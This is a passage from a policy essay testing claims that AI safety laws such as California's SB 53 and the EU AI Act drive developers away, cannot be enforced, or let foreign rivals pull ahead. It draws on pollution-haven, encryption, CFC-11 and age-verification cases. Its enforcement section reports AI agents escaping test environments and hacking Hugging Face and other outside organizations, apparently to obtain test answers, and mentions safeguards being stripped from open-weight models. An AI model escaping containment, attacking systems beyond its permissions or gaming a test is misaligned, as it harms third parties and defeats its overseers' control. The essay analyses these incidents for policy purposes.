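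Uber was also unusual in leaving over the rule. When it left, 20 other companies held California permits, including Google, Tesla and General Motors' Cruise. Uber itself partially returned, applying for a permit and getting one in March 2017, less than three months after leaving. By the time of the crash, the number of companies with permits had more than doubled, to about 50.

The permit was a location rule that applied to cars on California's roads. Arizona's roads were a good substitute for testing, and Uber could move its 16 cars there cheaply. But a company that wants to sell rides in San Francisco has to drive there, so for that business the permit works like a market-access rule. A state with such a rule can therefore lose some of an industry's research while keeping its sales.

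### Do environmental rules drive factories abroad?

The three cases above are famous because something moved, and we rarely hear about companies that complained but stayed. Economists have looked for a general pattern by studying pollution havens, places that attract polluting industries because their environmental rules are weak. A rule about a factory's emissions is a location rule, and the owner can usually move the factory abroad and ship its products back. If strict rules generally drove industries away, we should see the effect in polluting industries.

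Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995) reviewed the early studies in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* and found that estimated effects on trade and factory location were mostly small, statistically insignificant or sensitive to the method. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) covered two more decades of research with better data. It concluded that stricter environmental rules have some adverse effects on trade, jobs and factory location, especially at first and in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects were small compared with other influences on where companies produce.

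Some estimates are large enough to matter. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. Industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports. In the average industry, those costs accounted for about 10 percent of the growth in trade. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that American multinationals subject to stricter air pollution rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. They didn't particularly favor developing countries, though we would expect them to if they had been looking for the weakest rules.

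Moving within a country is easier than moving abroad, and regulation seems to have a larger effect on it. The US Clean Air Act imposes stricter rules on factories in counties that fail to meet air quality standards. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, estimated that over the first 15 years those counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries, relative to counties that met the standards. Some of these jobs moved to cleaner counties, so this figure overstates the national loss. A state that regulates AI developers based on their location faces a similar risk, because they could move to another state.

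The usual explanation for the small international effects is that pollution control costs most factories little compared with wages, energy, transport and skilled workers. In the exit condition, C is small and M is large. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) adds that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs tend to be the hardest to move, so averages across all industries understate the response of the mobile ones. AI developers can move more easily than steel mills, so the small average effects are less reassuring in their case. However, SB 53 probably costs them a much smaller share of revenue than pollution control costs a steel mill.

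### Where AI developers have been since SB 53

OpenAI made a milder version of its prediction before SB 53 passed. In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "CEQA for AI innovation" could cause California to fall behind other states or even other countries. The phrase refers to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which made it much harder to build housing in the state.

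SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and so far the industry has grown rapidly in California. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to roughly 5,300 by late September 2026, according to *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026). Not all of them work in California, but the company had 17,000 square feet of offices in San Francisco in 2023 and now has nearly a million in the city's Financial District. It also has a 13-year lease on a building that it will move into during 2027, which it would be unlikely to have signed if it expected to leave soon.

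OpenAI has expanded too. In November, *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the company's hardware venture with the designer Jony Ive had leased 115,000 square feet in the same district. OpenAI also signed one of the major leases that helped reduce Silicon Valley's office vacancy rate to 14.1 percent in the second quarter, according to *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south* (Neely, 2026).

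The figures for the whole industry are similar. Tenants leased about 6.4 million square feet of office space in San Francisco from January to mid-June 2026, and The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026) attributes the surge largely to venture-backed AI startups. Dina (2026), in *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand*, reports that AI companies account for 46 percent of the demand for tech offices in the United States, up 85 percent in a year, and that one San Francisco district has a quarter of it. Comparing San Francisco with the whole country is more informative than looking at California's growth alone, because a boom could have raised demand everywhere while California's share fell.

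There is no sign that SB 53 drove xAI or any other frontier developer out of California. xAI might look like an exception because it had been based in Palo Alto and SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas, acquired it in early 2026. But SpaceX announced its move from California in July 2024, more than a year before Newsom signed SB 53, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, cited a California law about schools and students' gender identity as the reason. xAI had also built its main data center in Tennessee in 2024.

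OpenAI's decision to stay in California is weaker evidence than it looks. In October 2025, a month after Newsom signed SB 53, the company promised the state's attorney general that it would remain there, as part of an agreement that allowed it to restructure its business. It presumably wouldn't have promised this if it had thought the law intolerable. But the promise has since given it a reason to stay that is unrelated to the cost of complying.

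This evidence counts against the prediction that even a light law would cause an exodus. It is weak evidence about SB 1047, which would have imposed heavier duties and the risk of large damages. Complying with SB 53 costs so much less than moving thousands of employees that developers would probably have stayed even if it had been a location rule, so we can't credit the market-access design with keeping them. To credit the design, we would need to see companies stay under a rule so expensive that they would have left if leaving had let them escape it. The record also covers less than a year, while the test proposed earlier for Chamber of Progress's prediction gave companies two years to leave.

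### AI products withheld from the European Union

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also threatened to leave Europe. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, he said that OpenAI would try to comply but would cease operating there if it couldn't. Two days later he said that the company had no plans to leave. By August 2025 OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it cited this in its letter to Newsom as a reason for California to treat it as already compliant.

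Companies have often kept individual products out of the EU, though, usually for a few months.

| Product | Wait in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Italy only) | Four weeks in spring 2023, after OpenAI had already launched it there | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot | About two months after its release in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | Nine months, from the postponed launch in June 2024 to March 2025 | Data protection |
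| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | Withheld from September 2024, with no date for release | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Five months after the American launch in October 2024 | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's Siri AI on the iPhone and iPad | Withheld in June 2026, with no date for release | Digital Markets Act |

Four of these cases were about data protection law, and the other two were about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to open certain products to their rivals. None was about AI safety rules. Most happened before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so those cases can't show how companies would react to those duties.

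Siri AI is the best test so far, because Apple announced it ten months after the duties took effect. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* that it would withhold this new version of its assistant from European iPhones and iPads but offer it on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset. The AI Act applies to all four devices. The DMA, a competition law, requires some operating systems to work with competitors' products, but of the four, only those of the iPhone and iPad are covered. The pattern therefore fits Apple's explanation that the DMA was the obstacle, and suggests that the AI Act wasn't one.

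Even so, we should be careful about accepting a company's account of why it withheld a product. Apple said regulators had rejected every solution it proposed (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026), while the EU blamed Apple for the delay (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). Apple has an interest in making its European customers angry at a law it wants changed, and withholding a popular product is a good way to do that. Products also arrive late for ordinary reasons such as translation. To measure a law's effect, researchers would need to compare delays in the EU with delays in similar countries that don't have the law.

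Throughout this period, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI kept their offices in Europe and continued to sell other products there. This is what we would expect under the exit condition, because postponing one product costs a company much less than giving up a market of about 450 million people. The delay of Siri AI is evidence that Europeans may lose benefits, which is a jeopardy claim. Citing it as evidence that regulation drives companies away confuses postponing a product with leaving the market.

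A developer based in California would not escape SB 53 by withholding a model from the state's market. The law covers developers that train a large model, whether or not they release it, and some of its reporting duties extend to models used only internally. A San Francisco company that refused to sell its newest model to Californians would lose those sales and still have to file the reports.

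## Testing the claim that the rules cannot be enforced

A developer that can't escape SB 53 by moving or by withholding a model could still break the law. If it could do so without penalty, the law would be futile. A critic who calls a rule unenforceable could mean several different things, because enforcement depends on four questions.

1. Can anyone detect a breach? An inspector can see whether a car has seat belts, but it is much harder to see whether an AI company ran the safety tests it promised.
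2. Can anyone attribute the breach to a particular person or company? Investigators may learn that someone has leaked a program without learning who did it.
3. Is the penalty large enough? Suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule and has a probability p of paying a fine F. Breaking the rule pays on average if G > pF. A company that saves $10 million by skipping a test, and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, comes out ahead unless the fine exceeds $50 million. Lost customers and lawsuits can count toward F as well.
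4. Does partial compliance still help? If every factory does a little damage, a rule that half of them obey prevents about half the damage. If one factory could do all of it, obedience by the others is worth less.

A rule can do badly on one of these and still be worth having. Police miss most speeding, but speed limits still save lives because enough drivers fear a ticket. Governments got lead out of gasoline by regulating refineries, so they didn't have to police motorists. Refineries are a chokepoint, a stage that nearly all of an activity must pass through and that few parties control.

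A safety rule can reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe even if some companies ignore it. Critics often assume that partial compliance is worthless because one reckless company could cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing one in a given year, which makes the total risk almost 10 percent. If nine obey a rule that cuts their risk to 0.1 percent each, and the tenth ignores it, the total falls to about 2 percent. The rule would backfire only if it raised the tenth company's own risk above about 9 percent, perhaps because that company took over work the others had given up.

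### American encryption abroad

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a license to export it. The main purpose was to keep foreign communications readable for American intelligence agencies. Browser makers therefore offered a strong version to Americans and a weak one to everyone else. The weak version used 40-bit keys, of which there are only about a trillion. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a student in France, found the key to one message in eight days by searching on about 120 ordinary workstations.

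Strong encryption was already available abroad by then. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon turned up in other countries. The software had clearly left the United States, but proving who had exported it was harder. Federal investigators spent about three years on Zimmermann's case and dropped it in January 1996 without charging him.

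Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption software. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. The US government lifted most of the export controls in January 2000.

The controls did change what large American companies sold, and many foreign users took the browser with weak encryption that they were offered. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council advised the government to relax the controls gradually but not to eliminate them. Partial compliance gave the intelligence agencies some of what they wanted. It also did lasting damage, which a critic who called the controls merely futile would have missed. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade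 encryption and that attackers could trick some browsers, including some in the United States, into using it.

### Age checks on pornographic websites

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring pornographic websites to verify that visitors were adults, and many other states followed. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) studied what people in those states searched for on Google. It compared each state with a group of states without such a law, weighted so that the group's searches had followed a similar path before the law.

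Three months after the laws took effect, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51 percent. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply had risen by 48.1 percent, and searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, had risen by 23.6 percent. Sites often complied by blocking everyone in a state instead of checking ages, so some of the people who went elsewhere were adults who could legally visit the site.

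The 51% fall and the 48% rise are percentages of different totals, so they don't show that displacement cancelled almost the entire effect. If the complying site started with 100 searches and the other site with 50, the first lost 51 and the second gained only 24. The study also measured searches rather than visits, and it doesn't show how many of the people searching were children, whom the laws were meant to protect.

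Still, people clearly got around the laws by using sites that didn't check ages. Regulators could easily identify those sites, but they had trouble penalizing companies that were based abroad and had little to lose in the state. People would get around an AI rule in the same way if they could easily switch to an equally capable model from a company that ignored the rule. Switching could also make them less safe if that company had weaker safeguards.

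### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a temporary order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the block, then recovered. Data on Google searches and on the use of Tor, an anonymity network, showed a significant increase in the use of tools to bypass internet restrictions.

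The loss of output is less certain than the evasion. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. They reported that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

The Italian authority was trying to change OpenAI's behavior, and it partly succeeded, even though the block was a poor way to keep Italians away from ChatGPT. OpenAI restored the service on April 28 after giving users more information about their data, letting them object to its use in training, and asking them to confirm their age. The authority could get these changes without catching anyone who evaded the block, because it only had to deal with one company that wanted to return to the Italian market.

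### Finding illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required countries to phase out CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used in insulating foam. Production was supposed to end worldwide by 2010. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, but the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere should still have fallen at a steady or increasing rate.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons a year, or 25 percent, and thought that someone was probably making the gas again. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

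Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down the source. The stations recorded spikes in CFC-11 when air arrived from certain places. The researchers combined these records with models of the wind and estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tons more each year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that 18 Chinese companies admitted using CFC-11 in foam.

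China inspected foam factories and acted against illegal producers. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021) found that by 2019 the region's emissions had returned to their level before 2013. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka et al., 2021) estimated that annual global emissions fell by 18,000 tons between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000.

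Enforcement was far from perfect. Scientists took more than five years to report the breach, they couldn't locate the source of all the new emissions, and China paid no fine under the treaty. But the world had emitted more than 300,000 tons a year in the late 1980s, so the illegal increase was less than 5 percent of what the treaty was meant to eliminate. Anyone who cited the cheating in 2018 as proof that the ban was futile would have been wrong.

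Independent scientists could detect the CFC-11 because it spreads through the whole atmosphere, where they can measure it without the producer's permission. Nobody can detect a skipped AI safety test this way, so AI regulators depend more on information from companies and from the equipment those companies use.

### Chips, data centers and company secrets

Training a frontier model takes a lot of equipment. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, but in a large training run it might reach 40 percent of that. Reaching SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 29,000 of these chips running for 100 days. Newer chips are faster, so a developer needs fewer of them, but a training run of this size is still a large industrial project. Few companies can afford it, one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the advanced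 chips, and a big data center is visible from above and needs a large supply of electricity.

These chokepoints make it fairly easy to identify frontier developers. A government could also require chip sellers and data center operators to report very large customers, much as banks report large cash deposits. However, a satellite image of a data center doesn't show what the developer is training there, let alone whether it is following its safety framework. As training methods improve, developers will also be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, so a coverage threshold that now catches nearly all such models will eventually miss some.

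*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, describes the law as a combination of trust and verification. Companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The report concludes that California needs more capacity for evaluation and must make sure that developers give the government enough information about serious incidents. The state started with little capacity. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late 2025 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was still planning to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists".

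### Models that anyone can copy

Chokepoints matter much less once a model's trained parameters are public. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the parameters online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, using far less equipment than the original training required.

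Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a rule that requires the developer to monitor users, fix flaws or shut the model down is unenforceable against copies that other people run. Partial compliance also helps less with open-weight models. If nine developers keep a dangerous model private and the tenth publishes a similar one, anyone can have it. But a rule could require tests before publication, when one identifiable company still decides whether to release the model. The inability to recall a model is a strong objection to rules that apply only after release, and a reason to enforce rules before it. Delay can also be valuable, since companies can use the time to repair software that the model would help people attack.

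Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, creates a related problem. In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1. One with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5 percent on a difficult high school mathematics competition, beating an earlier reasoning model more than four times its size.

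DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but a company can also distill a competitor's model without permission. The new model may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and its training may use too little computing power to trigger the rule. The original developer can look for customers who send suspiciously many or systematic requests, but these customers can hide their identities. Even if the developer identifies them, they may be in a country where its terms of service and its government's fines have little force.

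But a company can't distill a model it has no access to. If a rule makes a developer delay a release or limit what the model will answer, it also delays or limits what others can copy. A distilled model that appears six months later doesn't make the rule futile if those six months were useful. The objection is strongest when competitors are close to reaching the same abilities on their own.

### The first complaint under SB 53

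In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project said that the framework required safeguards for such a model, such as measures to prevent it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

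OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests. The company conceded that its framework was "ambiguous". It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

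The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and it has not publicly announced any penalty over the release. Its silence is weak evidence that OpenAI complied, and equally weak evidence that the law is unenforceable, since the office may have investigated and accepted OpenAI's reading.

An outside group with no access to OpenAI's computers spotted a possible breach within days by comparing the company's framework with the safety report published alongside the model. It could do this because SB 53 makes companies publish their frameworks. Deciding what counted as a breach was harder, because OpenAI had written the commitment itself, in words that it later called ambiguous. Clearer frameworks, rather than more inspectors, would solve this problem. SB 53 also allows a developer to avoid a similar dispute by rewriting the commitment before its next release.

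### State investigations after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California counted about 700 agents in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test.

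SB 53 had a gap here. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one caused neither. The law's ban on misleading statements has no such threshold, so the company could still have broken other parts of the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

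State attorneys general acted without waiting for new legislation. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*), and later that month Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month. Duball also reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly about to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. In a letter dated September 23, 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate the most advanced systems, arguing that the industry could not police itself (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut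 and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*).

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also says that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

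If this is right, detection is the weakest part of enforcement. A developer can't report an incident that it hasn't noticed, and the public may never hear about one that harms nobody outside the company. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim. Attribution took little time, because OpenAI acknowledged in July that its models were responsible. California's subpoenas have been less productive. According to the complaint, OpenAI has been "stonewalling" and has answered mostly with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted messages. The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

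The state sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its law on public nuisances. Both are far older than SB 53. The gap in SB 53 therefore doesn't prove that California is powerless. But the state might have brought the same case without SB 53, so supporters can't credit it with the lawsuit. The Florida Attorney General has also sued OpenAI, over ChatGPT's alleged harms to children and other users, in what he called the first such lawsuit by a state.

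Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too. In November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and asks for a court order, not money. If courts accept such cases, enforcement will depend less on whether the attorney general has enough staff.

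### The European Commission's investigations

Anthropic had a similar problem in the summer of 2026, when one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and broke into three outside organizations. The European Commission had gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act on August 2, and the two companies became the first test of those powers. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

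In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission faces a legal difficulty because the AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents, which both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover the stage of development at which these models escaped. That would be a serious weakness, but European lawmakers could correct it by narrowing the exemption, so it is an objection to the Act's present wording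 and not to every rule of this kind.

### Are the fines large enough?

The laws differ enormously in what they can cost a company. The table applies them to a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | 0.000005% |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
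| June 2026 draft bill in the House | $1 million per day | 0.73% if the breach lasts a year |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual revenue, here $1.5 billion | 3% |

This developer takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. A $1 million fine could still make it file a report on time, since filing costs little. But the fine would hardly make the company postpone a profitable model for a month to finish testing, because even if the state were certain to catch it, the fine would be trivial next to a month's sales. By comparison, a 10 percent chance of the EU's maximum fine would cost the developer $150 million on average. SB 53's penalties are therefore better suited to enforcing its paperwork duties than its requirement that companies follow their own safety frameworks, which can be much more expensive to obey.

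The number of violations matters as much as the fine for each. If a court counted only the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI admitted, and fined both defendants in California's lawsuit $2,500 for each, the total would be about $400,000. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Counting this way helped produce a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The Unfair Competition Law could therefore cost OpenAI more than SB 53 would, even though it has the smallest fine in the table.

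Courts and regulators can do more than impose fines. California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop practices the state alleges are unlawful, which could mean changing how the company tests its models. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model in the European market, withdraw it or recall it. If a developer sells its model as an online service and earns a fifth of its $50 billion annual revenue in Europe, losing that market for two months would cost it about $1.7 billion in sales, slightly more than the maximum fine. Ordering a developer to withdraw an open-weight model would do little about the copies Europeans had already downloaded.

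## Testing the claim that foreign rivals will pull ahead

California can sue OpenAI and the European Commission can fine it, but neither has much power over a Chinese developer that earns little in their markets. Many opponents of AI rules therefore argue that regulation restrains only the countries careful enough to adopt it, while less careful rivals develop the same technology anyway. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a strong version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk the technology poses and said American companies should be free to build it as fast as they can.

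Some people who want limits on AI share part of this worry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they want the limits to be shared partly because a company that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors.

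The argument can take any of the three forms. If the less careful rival causes more harm than the rule prevents, the rule is perverse. If the same dangerous models appear anyway, the rule is futile. If the main loss is American power, as Andreessen fears, the argument is a jeopardy claim, which could be true even if Chinese developers were extremely careful.

### What has to be true

As a perversity claim, the argument needs three premises.

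1. The rule noticeably slows the developers it covers.
2. The delay is longer than their lead over the rival.
3. The rival is less careful than they are.

A critic might reply that a rule can do harm without using up the whole lead, because a developer with a rival close behind will rush its safety tests. This is plausible, but the evidence for it would be shorter safety tests at the leading developers in California, regardless of what happens in China.

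Small delays can also add up. If a rule slows progress by 10 percent, the developers it covers lose about 36 days of progress each year, so a 93-day lead would be gone in roughly two and a half years. This assumes that the rival keeps its pace. A rival that advances partly by copying the leader will slow down too, because there is less to copy. A one-time delay, such as the time spent writing the first safety framework, doesn't accumulate.

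### How large is the American lead?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 privately. According to The Decoder, CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier and said the gap was widening, although DeepSeek had reported that the model was level with much newer American ones.

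The most recent comparison shows a smaller lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a proprietary model first matched each major open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real lead could be longer. It could also be shorter, since he didn't consider Chinese models whose weights are secret. China is already ahead among open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier.

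A difference in scores is harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, but a critic can't tell from a percentage alone whether a rule's delay would exceed the lead.

| Delay caused by the rule | If the lead is 3 months | If the lead is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
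| 2 weeks | US still leads by 2.5 months | US still leads by 7.5 months |
| 4 months | China leads by 1 month | US still leads by 4 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 9 months | China leads by 4 months |

The lead may also differ for the abilities that safety rules mostly cover. In July 2026 the British and American governments tested the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

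### Computing capacity

The gap in computing capacity is far wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated how many of Huawei's chips that power could run. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times that capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

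China's total production of AI chips is also small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and that its newest chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's output will therefore provide roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

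America's lead in computing power should reassure critics who worry about who has the most powerful AI, because it lets American developers run more experiments and serve more customers. It is less reassuring about safety, because a country can be far behind in total capacity and still have enough to train a dangerous model. The Inner Mongolia site could reach SB 53's computing threshold in about five weeks if its chips worked together as efficiently as Nvidia's.

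### Do the rules slow developers down?

Nothing so far suggests that SB 53 has delayed a model. The law requires documents and reports, most of which a developer can prepare while training continues. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes rapid releases across the industry eight months after the law took effect. These releases don't rule out a delay of a few days, but the claim that foreign rivals will pull ahead depends on a delay of months. The claim is much stronger as an objection to the MONITOR Act's approval requirement or the SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of progress.

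China also has its own rules, so a Chinese rival gains only the difference between the two countries' regulatory delays. If American rules delay a developer by two months and Chinese rules delay its rival by one, the rival gains one month.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the nearest thing to an experiment on what happens when a leading company stops and others continue. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI spent two weeks without some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. It announced the suspension on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold at the time, though smaller ones continued. From September 20 to October 1, the company paused training and evaluation of its most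 capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls the company has adopted since.

OpenAI says pausing hurt its competitive position, but the public record doesn't show by how much. The company launched GPT-6 Astra within weeks of announcing the August pause. Astra was already far enough along at the announcement for OpenAI to have preliminary results on its hacking abilities, so the launch is weak evidence that pausing does little competitive harm. In December an Anthropic model led the index that Raschka used, but an Anthropic model had also set a record on that index in June, before either pause.

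The pauses don't necessarily explain why K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, while Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind. This gap has always varied, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. K3.1 Pro's gap is also measured from when an Anthropic model reached its score, so a pause at OpenAI wouldn't have directly affected it. Any lost progress would most likely appear in the models OpenAI releases next year, when nobody will know what it would have released without the pauses. And two pauses totaling less than four weeks are weak evidence of what would happen under a rule that slows development for years.

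### Are Chinese developers less careful?

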